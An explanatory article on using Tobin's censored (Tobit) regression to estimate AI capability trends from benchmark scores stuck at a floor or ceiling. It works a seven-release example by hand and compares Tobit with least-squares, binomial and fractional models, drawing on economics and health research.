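# Estimating AI capability trends from floored and saturated benchmark scores with Tobit censored regression

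## What do scores of zero and 100 per cent leave unknown?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed rule for marking them. A model's score is usually the share it gets right, from 0% to 100%. Researchers, companies and governments plot the scores of successive models against their release dates and use the slope to measure the pace of progress. The slope can be misleading when many scores are at the bottom or top of the scale. A model that fails every task may or may not be close to solving one, and a model that solves every task may be able to solve harder ones. In 1958 the economist James Tobin proposed a regression for this kind of data, now called the Tobit model. It treats scores at either limit as censored, meaning that the underlying value may lie beyond the limit, and estimates the trend in the underlying values. Economists have used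 it for decades, but nobody appears to have published a study that fits it to AI benchmark scores.

*Latent capability* is the unobserved quantity that analysts take a benchmark score to reflect, and the *latent trend* is its change per unit of time. A benchmark's *floor* is the lowest score it can return in practice, which is often above zero, and its *ceiling* is the highest, which is often below 100%. A score equal to either one is a *limit score*, and any score between them is an *interior score*.

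### Where the floor and the ceiling lie

Guessing raises the floor of a multiple-choice test above zero. With four options per question, a model that picks at random scores 25% on average. If it can answer a share k of the questions and guesses at the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 40% corresponds to being able to answer only a fifth of the questions. Scores also vary by chance. On a 100-question test, random guessing scores between roughly 17% and 33% about 95% of the time, so scores of 22% and 29% could both come from random guessing. Guessing doesn't raise scores this way on tasks that ask for a working program or a finished design, so their floor is at or near zero.

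Faulty questions lower the ceiling. The best-documented case is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of the exam's questions contain errors, based on fourteen experts' recheck of 100 questions from each subject. The errors were of four kinds: a wrong answer in the key, no right option, more than one right option, or wording too unclear to answer. A model with perfect knowledge would score about 93.5% if it lost every faulty question, and about 95% if it got a quarter of them by luck.

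In virology, 57% of the checked questions had faults. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on the whole subject, but between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone. One of them, Llama 3.1 405B, moved from sixteenth place to joint first. An analyst who took 100% as the ceiling would have placed these models a little over halfway up the scale, even though they had little room left to improve on the sound questions.

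Benchmarks other than MMLU also contain faulty questions. According to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), mislabelled or bad questions account for more than half of frontier models' errors on most of the benchmarks it re-examined. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces errors in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in the answer key of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, into later benchmarks that reused the material without correcting it.

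The effective ceiling of a coding benchmark can be below 100% if some of its problems are flawed. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and a solution passes if it satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models could not solve consistently. Engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of those 82, the ceiling would be near 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up only six points in six months.

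But some models did pass problems of this kind. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, apparently with the help of details from its training data. Scores exceeded the apparent ceiling more clearly on the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken, which would suggest a ceiling of 70%, yet the best pass rate had already risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that they accept incomplete work. A count of faulty questions therefore gives only a rough idea of where a ceiling lies, and an analyst may have to estimate it from the scores.

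### Cut-off readings and missing ones

Suppose a cook weighs ten pumpkins on a kitchen scale that reads no higher than 5 kg. Three of them are heavier than that, and the cook writes down "5 kg" for each. The list has ten entries, but for three of them the cook knows only that the true weight is 5 kg or more. This is *censoring*, where an observation stays in the data but its value is known only to lie beyond a limit. If the cook instead left the three heavy pumpkins off the list, it would have seven entries and no sign that the others existed. This is *truncation*, where observations beyond the limit are missing from the data.

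Benchmark records contain both censored and missing scores. A score of 0% that appears in the table is censored, at least to a first approximation. When a developer stops publishing results on a test that its models have outgrown, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the later models have no entry at all. Unlike a missing score, a censored score still shows that a model existed on a certain date and that its capability lay at or beyond the limit of what the test could measure.

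### Seven releases, worked by hand

A small example shows how censoring distorts an ordinary trend line. A developer releases seven models, one every half-year. Latent capability rises by exactly 0.25 each time, from −0.25 to 1.25, on a scale where 0 is the benchmark's floor and 1 is its ceiling. The example has no noise and no faulty questions. A latent value of −0.25 means that the model is one half-year's growth below the floor, not that it gave a negative number of right answers. The last two rows of the table are later releases, which enter the example afterwards.

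| Release | Latent capability | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 8 (added later) | 1.5 | 1 |
| 9 (added later) | 1.75 | 1 |

Ordinary least squares, the usual way of fitting a trend, picks the line that minimises the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. To calculate its slope, we multiply each release's time from the middle release (−3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 or 3 half-years) by its recorded score. The nonzero products add up to −0.25 + 0.75 + 2 + 3 = 5.5. Dividing this by the sum of the squared times, 28, gives a slope of 0.196 per half-year, which is about a fifth below the true figure of 0.25.

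The same sum with the latent values gives 7/28, or exactly 0.25. The numerator is 1.5 lower with the recorded scores only because the first release is recorded 0.25 too high and the seventh 0.25 too low. These two releases affect the slope most because they are furthest from the middle in time. The fitted line also reaches about 1.09 at the seventh release, which is above the benchmark's maximum score of 1.

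Capability keeps growing at the same rate through releases 8 and 9, but both models score 1. Including them in the fit makes the slope 9/60, or 0.15, which is 40% too low. Each further release at the ceiling would bring the slope closer to zero, so an analyst who refitted the line every half-year would report a slowdown even though capability was growing steadily.

Scores of zero can create the opposite illusion. Someone who had only the first four scores (0, 0, 0.25, 0.5) might conclude that there was no progress at first and that it then began suddenly. The three interior scores alone would give the true slope of 0.25, but only because this example, unlike real scores, has no noise.

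### How common saturation is

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured *saturation* in 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but far below that level, they call it stagnation, which a better generation of models may end.

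Their saturation index compares the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark's leaderboard. They divide the gap between the two scores by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. If the result is R, the index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when there is no gap and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. For a score s, they take the squared standard error to be s(1 − s) divided by an effective number of questions. They use the square root of the true number of questions so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the comparison.

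On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high, and 14 of those reached 0.9 or more. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is not statistically significant, but if it is real, it makes trends harder to study, because the longest runs of scores come from the oldest benchmarks.

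The "nearly half" figure may depend heavily on how the index counts questions. Suppose a benchmark has 1,600 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. The index treats the 1,600 questions as an effective 40, so the standard error of the gap is 6.4 percentage points and the index is 0.91, which is very high saturation. A textbook calculation would count all 1,600 questions, giving a standard error of one point and an index of 0.02, which is low saturation.

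Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice. When they counted every question, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band (the study uses five). Counting every question can only lower the index, so this stricter rule would find fewer saturated benchmarks. The ranking therefore deserves more confidence than the number of benchmarks classed as saturated. They acknowledge that their sample leans towards widely used benchmarks, but those are the ones people fit trend lines to.

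### A benchmark that left its floor

The index's formula uses the best score so far in place of a ceiling and doesn't separately test whether scores are close to the ceiling. It therefore also gives a high value when models are bunched together at the bottom of the scale, as they are on the Remote Labor Index benchmark.

This benchmark consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, each with the client's brief and the work a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators decide whether an AI agent's version is at least as good as the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025 with results for six agents. The best, Manus, scored 2.5%, or about six projects, and the weakest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.8%,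 or about two. The saturation formula gives an index of about 0.94 for these launch scores, even though every agent failed nearly all the projects.

The agents still differed in ability. Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare the agents' work in pairs and judge which came closer to completing the project. They converted these judgements into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, which makes Manus the favourite in a direct comparison at odds of about seven to four. One agent ranked fifth by automation rate but third by Elo.

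Thirteen months later, the best score was well above the floor. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November 2026, and the results table on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives that model an automation rate of 41.3%. Three other recent models in the table score between 17.9% and 21.3%. Between the two dates, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* recorded a rise from 4.17% to 6.3%, then 8.3% and 15.8%. The best score rose by about 13 points in roughly the first eight months and by about 25 in the next few months.

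Capability may not have sped up to match this rise in scores. Steady growth can produce such a rise when nearly all of a benchmark's tasks are too hard at first and large numbers of them then come within reach. The test conditions also changed. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours per project, budgets of $50 or $150, and a second agent to criticise the work before submission, so part of the rise came from the set-up rather than the models. None of the launch scores was strictly a limit score, since even the weakest agent completed a project or two. They were interior scores so close to the floor that four projects separated the best agent from the worst.

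## How does Tobin's likelihood use scores at a limit?

Tobin's data resembled scores on a benchmark where many models score zero. His 1958 article was about household spending on durable goods, such as cars and appliances. Some households buy none in a given year, and no household can spend less than zero, so a plot of spending against income shows a row of points at zero and a rising cloud above it. Amemiya (1982), in the survey *Tobit Models*, reports that Tobin fitted his model to 735 nonfarm households from the Surveys of Consumer Finances. Tobin modelled the share of disposable income that each household spent on durables as a function of the age of the head of the household and the household's liquid assets relative to its income.

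Amemiya explains the zeros by supposing that each household has an amount it would like to spend and buys only if that amount exceeds the price of the cheapest item on sale. A household that almost bought a car and one that never considered buying one both appear in the data as zero.

Tobin wrote of "limited dependent variables". The economist Arthur Goldberger introduced the name "Tobit" in a 1964 textbook, because the model resembles probit, an older regression for yes-or-no outcomes. Another explanation traces the name to Herman Wouk's novel *The Caine Mutiny*, which features a brilliant midshipman called Tobit. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with James Tobin* (1996), Tobin recalls training as a naval officer alongside Wouk in 1942. Greene's *Censored Data and Truncated Distributions* (2005) gives both explanations.

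Few economists used the model before 1970. Amemiya attributes its later spread to better household surveys and faster computers, and lists applications to charitable giving, hours of work and arrests after release from prison. *Tobit at Fifty* (Enami and Mullahy, 2008) traces its adoption in health economics. Biometricians and engineers had meanwhile developed their own censored regressions to study how long patients survive and how long machines run before failing.

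### From a latent line to a likelihood

For a benchmark, the model starts from a straight line in latent capability:

y* = a + bt + e

Here y* is the latent capability of an AI model released at time t, on a scale where 0 is the benchmark's floor and 1 is its ceiling. The constant a is the level of the trend line at time zero, and b is its slope, the latent trend that an analyst wants to estimate. The error e is how far the AI model is above or below the trend line. The Tobit model assumes that e is normally distributed with mean zero and the same standard deviation, s, for every AI model.

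The recorded score y equals y* when y* is between 0 and 1. The score is recorded as 0 when y* is 0 or less, and as 1 when y* is 1 or more.

The *likelihood* of particular values of a, b and s measures how probable the recorded scores would be if those values were true. Tobin used maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the likelihood as large as possible. The likelihood is a product with one factor for each score, and the kind of factor depends on whether the score is at a limit. The derivation below follows *Tobit and Selection* (Cameron and Trivedi, 2006) and adds a ceiling.

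An interior score gives the latent value exactly, so the error must have been y − a − bt. Its factor is the height of the bell curve at that error:

(1/s) φ((y − a − bt)/s)

The function φ(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the height of a bell curve with standard deviation 1 at a distance z from its centre. Dividing the error by s expresses it in standard deviations, and the 1/s in front keeps the area under the curve equal to 1. The factor is largest when the line passes through the score and shrinks as the line moves away.

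A score at the floor gives less information. The latent value was at or below 0, so the error was at or below −(a + bt), and the factor is the probability of such an error:

Φ(−(a + bt)/s)

Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve's area to the left of z. It rises from 0 to 1, and Φ(0) is one half. For a score at the ceiling, the error must have been at least 1 − a − bt, which has probability Φ((a + bt − 1)/s).

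If the errors of different models are independent, the likelihood is the product of all these factors. With Π meaning "multiply over all scores of this kind", it is

L = Π(floor) Φ(−(a + bt)/s) × Π(interior) (1/s) φ((y − a − bt)/s) × Π(ceiling) Φ((a + bt − 1)/s)

Tobin's version has a floor but no ceiling, so it lacks the last product. People usually work with the logarithm of L, which turns the products into sums and peaks at the same values of a, b and s.

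The formula combines probabilities with densities. Φ is a probability and can't exceed 1, so its logarithm is never positive. The height of a bell curve is a density, which can exceed 1 when the curve is narrow. Combining the two doesn't distort comparisons between lines, because only differences in log-likelihood matter. For example, measuring scores in percentage points instead of fractions would lower every interior term by 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, but the differences between lines would stay the same.

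### Two lines through the seven releases

For the seven releases in the worked example, time t again runs from −3 to 3 half-years, and s is fixed at 0.10. The true line has a = 0.5 and slope b = 0.25. The least-squares line has the same a, because the recorded scores average 0.5, but its b is only 0.196.

| Release | Recorded score | True line predicts | Its log-likelihood term | Least-squares line predicts | Its log-likelihood term |
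|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.006 | −0.089 | −0.206 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.693 | 0.107 | −1.952 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.384 | 0.304 | 1.240 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.384 | 0.5 | 1.384 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.384 | 0.696 | 1.240 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | −0.693 | 0.893 | −1.952 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.006 | 1.089 | −0.206 |
| Total | | | 2.75 | | −0.45 |

The true line passes through the three interior scores, so each contributes the logarithm of the bell curve's peak to the log-likelihood, ln(1/(0.10 × √(2π))) = 1.384. At release 2 the line predicts exactly 0. An error is as likely to be negative as positive, so the chance of a score at the floor is one half, and the release contributes ln(0.5) = −0.693. At release 1 the prediction is 2.5 standard deviations below the floor, so a score of 0 is nearly certain and the contribution is ln(0.994) = −0.006. At the ceiling, release 6 contributes the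 same amount as release 2, and release 7 the same as release 1.

The totals differ by 3.20, so the recorded scores are about 25 times as likely under the true line as under the least-squares line. Releases 2 and 6 account for 2.52 of that difference. The least-squares line predicts 0.107 for release 2, which scored 0, and 0.893 for release 6, which scored 1. With s at 0.10, each of those scores has a probability of only 14% under that line. The interior scores account for 0.29 of the difference.

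### Evidence on one side only

Release 7 scored 1, and the true line predicts 1.25 for it. Least squares flattens the line to reduce that gap, but the Tobit likelihood barely penalizes a prediction above the ceiling. The next table shows the term that a score of 1 contributes under various predictions, with s at 0.10, and the term it would contribute if it were an exact measurement.

| Predicted latent value | Term if 1 is a ceiling score | Term if 1 is an exact measurement |
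|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −3.78 | −0.62 |
| 0.9 | −1.84 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | −0.69 | 1.38 |
| 1.1 | −0.17 | 0.88 |
| 1.25 | −0.01 | −1.74 |
| 1.5 | 0.00 | −11.12 |

The exact-measurement term peaks at 1 and falls on both sides. The ceiling term rises steeply until the prediction passes 1, then levels off just below zero. Raising the prediction from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the ceiling term by nearly 2, but raising it from 1.25 to 1.5, or from 1.5 to 150, changes the term by less than 0.01. A ceiling score is therefore strong evidence that the model wasn't far below the ceiling, but almost no evidence of how far above it the model was. Similarly, a floor score is strong evidence that the model wasn't far above the floor, but almost no evidence of how far below it the model was.

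A benchmark with only limit scores therefore can't determine a slope. Suppose six successive models all score 0. Any line that stays far below the floor makes those scores practically certain, whether it rises, falls or stays flat. If the first three models score 0 and the next three score 1, the data show that capability rose. But any line that is well below 0 at the third release and well above 1 at the fourth fits them almost perfectly, whether its slope is 2 per release or 20.

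Amemiya shows that if an analyst knows only whether each observation was at the limit, the data can determine the ratio b/s but not b and s separately, however many observations there are. Such data could show that capability grows by two standard deviations of the error per half-year, but not how many benchmark points that is. The interior scores supply the unit of measurement, and the limit scores then narrow down which lines are plausible.

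### Why the example fixes the spread

In an ordinary analysis, the computer estimates s together with a and b. That fails here because the example has no noise. The true line passes exactly through the three interior scores, so each contributes −ln(s) − 0.919 to the log-likelihood, a term that grows without bound as s shrinks. The true line's log-likelihood is 2.75 at s = 0.10, 9.67 at 0.01 and 16.58 at 0.001. Every further tenfold reduction adds about 6.9, so there is no best value of s.

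Real scores normally prevent this because they don't fall exactly on a line. Each interior term contains −(y − a − bt)²/(2s²), and if the line misses even one interior score, that penalty outweighs the gain from a smaller s once s is small enough. But the problem can arise with real data when a benchmark has only two interior scores from different dates. A line always passes through both, and if it also puts the limit scores on the correct sides of the limits, the likelihood again has no maximum. The analyst must then get s from other data, such as repeated tests of similar models.

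When the data do have noise, a computer searches for the peak by trial and improvement, and a search can stop on a minor peak if the surface has more than one. Olsen (1978), in *Note on the Uniqueness of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, removed that worry for the Tobit model by rewriting the likelihood in different parameters. For a trend line they are g = a/s, d = b/s and h = 1/s, and the three kinds of log-likelihood term become

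- floor: ln Φ(−g − dt)
- interior: ln(h) − (hy − g − dt)²/2 − 0.919
- ceiling: ln Φ(g + dt − h)

Each of these is a concave function of g, d and h, meaning its graph never curves upwards. A sum of concave functions is also concave, and a concave surface can't have two separate peaks. As Amemiya notes, standard search methods such as Newton–Raphson will therefore always reach the top. The analyst then converts back with s = 1/h and b = d/h. However, a concave surface may have no peak, as in the noise-free example, where it keeps rising as h grows.

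### The best line is steeper than the true one

With s held at 0.10, the seven releases do have a best line, with a slope of 0.303. Its log-likelihood is 3.56, compared with 2.75 for the true line.

One way to find the line that maximises Tobin's likelihood is the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, which Amemiya describes for a Tobit model. The algorithm starts with any line and replaces each limit score with the average latent value that the line implies for an AI model known to lie beyond that limit. It then fits a new line to the completed data by least squares, and repeats both steps until the line stops changing.

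For a floor score with predicted value m, we fill in the average latent value at or below the floor, m − s φ(m/s)/Φ(−m/s). The least-squares line predicts 0.107 for release 2, and models with that prediction that score at the floor have an average latent value of −0.051, so we fill in −0.051. For release 1, the prediction is −0.089 and the filled-in value is −0.122. By symmetry, releases 6 and 7 get 1.051 and 1.122. Least squares on the completed data raises the slope from 0.196 to 0.230. The next two rounds give 0.248 and 0.260, and the slope then rises gradually to 0.303.

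Adding releases 8 and 9 leaves this estimate unchanged to three decimal places, because the line already puts both models far above the ceiling. The Tobit estimate therefore avoids the false slowdown that these releases cause in the least-squares line, but it is 21% too high, about as far off as the original least-squares slope.

The cause is releases 2 and 6, whose latent values are exactly 0 and 1. The method assumes errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the data had such errors, release 2's latent value would be below 0 half the time, giving a score of 0, and above 0 the other half, giving an interior score that averages 0.08.

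These two outcomes pull the line in opposite directions, each with a strength equal to the rate at which the log-likelihood changes as the predicted value moves. A score of 0 pulls the prediction down at a rate of φ(0)/Φ(0) divided by s, which is 7.98. An interior score y pulls it up at a rate of y/s², which is also 7.98 for the average interior score of 0.08. Each outcome happens half the time, so over many such models the pulls would cancel and leave the line at its true position. The example has only the downward pull at release 2 and only the upward pull at release 6, so the line tilts. Smaller assumed errors reduce the tilt, and with s at 0.01 the best slope is 0.255.

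### What more data can promise

Maximum likelihood is *consistent*, meaning that its estimates settle on the true values as the data grow. Amemiya explains that this is essentially because the average pull on every parameter is zero at the true values.

Tobin had assumed that the standard theory of maximum likelihood covered the new model. Cameron and Trivedi point out that this wasn't obvious, because the likelihood is an unusual mix of densities and probabilities. Fifteen years later, Amemiya (1973), in *Regression Analysis when the Dependent Variable Is Truncated Normal*, proved that the estimates are strongly consistent, meaning that they converge to the true values with probability one. The paper also showed that in large samples they scatter around those values in a bell curve, which justifies the usual standard errors and confidence intervals. Economists now call Tobin's model censored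 rather than "truncated", the word in Amemiya's title.

The proof applies to large samples, and seven or even thirty releases aren't a large sample. It doesn't bound the error of an estimate from a small sample. More releases also improve the estimate only if they come from the period when the benchmark could still distinguish between models. Once the benchmark is saturated, each new model adds a term of practically zero to the log-likelihood, so even a hundred of them would add practically no information about the slope beyond what the first few provided.

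Consistency also depends on the model's assumptions. According to Amemiya, the estimates remain consistent when the errors of successive observations are correlated, which is useful because a developer's consecutive models are likely to share strengths and weaknesses. They lose consistency when the errors have unequal variance or aren't normal, although ordinary linear regression generally remains consistent in both cases.

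Tobit estimation also requires the correct limits. Carson and Sun (2007), in *The Tobit Model with a Non-zero Threshold*, show that assuming a limit of zero makes the standard estimator inconsistent when the true limit is some other, unknown value. They were concerned with economic data in which a zero means "below the minimum purchase", but faulty benchmark questions pose a similar problem because they can lower the highest attainable score to an unknown value below 100%.

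Suppose errors in the answer key kept every model in the example from scoring above 0.9, so releases 6 and 7 both scored 0.9. With s at 0.10 and the ceiling correctly set to 0.9, the best slope is 0.29. If the analyst leaves the ceiling at 1, the two scores of 0.9 enter the likelihood as exact measurements of capability, and the slope falls to 0.20. A Tobit fit with the wrong ceiling can thus produce the same false slowdown it was meant to remove.

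### How far least squares falls short

A simpler remedy would be to fit an ordinary least-squares line and then correct its slope. Greene (1981), in *On the Asymptotic Bias of the Ordinary Least Squares Estimator*, showed that if the explanatory variable is itself normally distributed, the fitted slope in a large sample approaches the true slope multiplied by the probability that an observation isn't at the limit. Dividing the fitted slope by the share of observations not at the limit therefore recovers the true slope.

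Cameron and Trivedi provide a check by simulating desired hours of work for 250 people, with a true slope of 1,000 hours per unit of log wage. They set negative hours to zero, which left 148 people with positive hours. Least squares on all 250 gave a slope of 587. Dividing that by the share with positive hours, 148/250, gives 992, which is close to the true slope even though the log wages were evenly spaced, not normally distributed.

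Release dates can be evenly spaced too, but the same correction fails on the seven releases. Three of the seven scores are interior, so the correction divides 0.196 by 3/7 and gives 0.458, nearly twice the true slope.

Censoring removed only about a fifth of the slope, even though more than half the scores are at a limit, because a least-squares slope is a weighted average of the steps between successive scores. Evenly spaced dates give the middle steps the most weight, and censoring flattened only the first and last steps, which together carry 6/28 of it. Greene describes the results as fairly robust approximations outside the cases the paper covers exactly. Amemiya is more cautious and says one can't use the correction with confidence until we know how it behaves with non-normal explanatory variables. Amemiya's caution seems right for a benchmark with both a floor and a ceiling.

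### Growth in capability and growth in scores

Greene shows that the rate at which the *expected score* rises at a given moment equals the latent slope multiplied by the probability of an interior score at that moment. This result holds with one limit or two and for any continuous distribution of errors.

In the example, s is 0.10 and the latent trend rises steadily by 0.25 per half-year. The expected score rises at a rate of only 0.002 per half-year when the trend is at −0.25, 0.125 when it crosses the floor, the full 0.25 in the middle of the scale, and 0.125 again at the ceiling. An analyst who reports a Tobit slope should say that it refers to latent capability, since the next model's score may rise by much less.

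In 1980 John McDonald and Robert Moffitt split the growth of the expected score into two parts. One part comes from models that already score above the floor and now score higher. The other comes from a growing chance of scoring above the floor at all. With a single limit at zero, the split is

change in expected score = P × (change in M) + M × (change in P)

where P is the probability of a score above zero and M is the average score of models that get one. Spermann and Sommerfeld (2008), in *Marginal Effects in the Tobit model*, set out the formulas for both changes.

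When the example's trend crosses the floor, P is 0.5, M is 0.08, and the ceiling is far enough away to ignore. Visible progress totals 0.125 per half-year. Of that, 0.045 comes from higher scores among models already above zero, and 0.080, or 64%, comes from more models getting above zero. The second share falls to 37% when the trend reaches 0.1, and it is almost zero by the middle of the scale.

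The proportions change along the trend, so a single pair of percentages can't describe a benchmark's whole history. In *The Usefulness and Uselessness of the Decomposition of Tobit Coefficients*, Kang (2007) argues that McDonald and Moffitt didn't highlight two limitations of their split, and that sociologists who overlooked these limitations published misleading results.

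## Are benchmark scores really censored measurements?

Tobin's likelihood assumes that a score of zero is a censored measurement of an underlying quantity that can fall below zero. This is plausible for a household that almost bought a car, but less obvious for an AI model that fails all 50 tasks on a benchmark. Zero is also an accurate count of the tasks the model solved, and that count cannot be lower than 0 or higher than 50.

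### Two readings of zero out of fifty

If benchmark scores are censored measurements, the capability they reflect extends past the limits of the test, so models with different capabilities can get the same score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a persuasive example. OpenAI's early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. The later models o1 and o3 would probably both score near the maximum on WinoGrande, a far easier benchmark.

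On the fractional reading, the score estimates a probability of success, which must lie between 0 and 1. A model with a small positive probability of success can still score 0 by chance, but the 0 doesn't stand in for a negative value. If a model has probability p of solving each task, and the attempts are independent, it fails all 50 tasks with probability (1 − p)^50. That probability drops to 5% when p is 0.058, so 0 out of 50 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 5.8%. Similarly, 50 out of 50 is compatible with a success rate as low as 94.2%.

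The natural regression for such counts is binomial. The probability of k successes in n attempts is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. To fit a trend, an analyst also needs a *link function*, the curve assumed to turn latent capability into an expected score. The usual choice is the logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + bt))), which approaches 0 and 1 without ever reaching them. Maximum likelihood then picks the a and b that make the observed counts most probable.

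A binomial model uses the number of tasks, which the Tobit likelihood leaves out. Zero out of 500 limits the success rate to about 0.6%, while zero out of 50 limits it only to about 6%, yet both results enter the Tobit likelihood as the same floor score. The binomial model also shows how imprecise some interior scores are. At the launch of the Remote Labor Index, the weakest agent completed about two of 240 projects and the best about six. The 95% intervals for their success rates overlap, at roughly 0.1% to 3.0% and 0.9% to 5.4%.

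Published tables often give percentages without counts, and some benchmarks award partial credit. The economists Leslie Papke and Jeffrey Wooldridge proposed a method for such data in 1996, in a study of the share of employees who join their firm's retirement plan. For a score y and a predicted mean G, their method maximises the sum of

y ln(G) + (1 − y) ln(1 − G)

This is the binomial log-likelihood for a single attempt, with a fraction in place of the usual 0 or 1. It can be used with scores of exactly 0 and 1. Its estimates are consistent as long as the curve for the mean is right, even if the scores don't follow a binomial distribution.

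A score of zero has much the same effect in a binomial model as in Tobit. A model with a 1% chance of solving each task fails all 50 tasks 61% of the time. At 0.1% the figure is 95%, and at 0.01% it is 99.5%. Lowering the chance from 0.1% to 0.01% is a large step on the logistic scale, but it barely changes the probability of a zero. A zero is therefore evidence against high capability, but it barely distinguishes between low levels. Someone who believes that capability continues past the benchmark's limits can use a binomial model instead of Tobit.

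The Tobit and logistic models differ in their units and in how they explain errors. A Tobit slope is in benchmark points, on a scale that extends linearly past the benchmark's minimum and maximum scores. A logistic slope is in log-odds, where the step from 50% to 73% is about as large as the step from 95% to 98%.

### What repeated runs reveal

Repeated attempts at the same task offer some evidence about which description is better. METR, a research non-profit, tests AI agents on software tasks and runs each agent six times per task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

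Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this pattern across 26 AI models and 228 tasks. If runs were independent and succeeded with the probability predicted by a standard logistic fit, about 60% of the sets of runs would be unanimous, but 83% were. They therefore use a beta-binomial model, in which each pairing of an AI model with a task has its own success probability, drawn from a distribution around the predicted one. All runs of a pairing share that probability, so they tend to agree.

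The 5.8% upper bound on the success rate assumes 50 independent attempts. If the attempts were five runs on each of ten tasks, and the runs on each task always agreed, the test would contain only ten independent results and the bound would rise to 26%.

The high agreement gives the censored reading some support, because most tasks seem to be either within a model's reach or beyond it. But a benchmark score is still the share of tasks within reach. It rises above 0 when the easiest task comes within reach and reaches 1 when the hardest does, and its path in between depends on how the difficulties are spread. The path could be a straight line with sharp corners at 0 and 1, but an S-shaped curve is at least as likely if a few tasks are much easier or harder than the rest.

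### The same argument over hospitals and health

Economists who study efficiency have argued about Tobit for years. Data envelopment analysis compares organisations such as hospitals by how much they produce from their staff, beds and money. It gives a score of 1 to those that no combination of the others outperforms, and lower scores to the rest. Analysts often regress these scores on features such as size or location. Because many organisations score exactly 1, many analysts have treated the scores as censored and used Tobit.

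McDonald (2009), in *Using least squares and tobit in second stage DEA efficiency analyses*, argues that DEA efficiency scores are not censored, because they are fractions by construction and no higher efficiency goes unrecorded. Tobit is inappropriate on this view, while ordinary least squares is a consistent estimator. Hypothesis tests in large samples can use standard errors that allow for unequal variance. McDonald sees some advantages in Papke and Wooldridge's method but notes that it is more complex. *Fractional regression models for second stage DEA efficiency analyses* (2010) also rejects the linear model, arguing that neither it nor Tobit describes how such scores could arise.

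McDonald's argument applies when the scores describe how the organisations in the sample compare with one another. An analyst who wants to measure their efficiency against an unknown best practice has a different problem, because a hospital that scores 1 may still fall well short of that practice. Likewise, a benchmark score can describe performance on 50 particular tasks or indicate a broader capability.

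Health researchers have the same dispute over utility scores, which rate a person's state of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Many people in a typical survey score exactly 1. *A Comparison of Methods for Analyzing Health-Related Quality-of-Life Measures* treats this as a ceiling effect and warns that regressions that ignore it can give biased coefficients. The argument is persuasive if the aim is to study health itself, because a questionnaire about pain and mobility problems can't separate an athlete from someone who merely has no complaints.

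Health economists multiply utility by years of life to compare treatments, and for that purpose a utility of 1.2 has no meaning. Pullenayegum, Tarride and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of Health Utility Data When Some Subjects Attain the Upper Bound*, simulated data, based on a diabetes study, in which true utility could not exceed 1. Tobit was biased, and so was a censored regression that fits medians instead of means. Least squares was unbiased in large samples, although its usual confidence intervals were too narrow. Robust standard errors or a bootstrap, which re-estimates the model on resampled data, gave acceptable intervals with 100 or more people.

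Their simulation shows what goes wrong when a model assumes censoring where there is none, but it can't settle whether real health is bounded, because they built the bound in. A related mistake is to fit Tobit and then read its coefficient as a change in the recorded score. *Calculating Utility Decrements Associated With an Adverse Event* (2011) examined published studies that did this when estimating how much an illness or injury lowers utility. The error often exceeded 10%, and it grew with the share of people at the ceiling.

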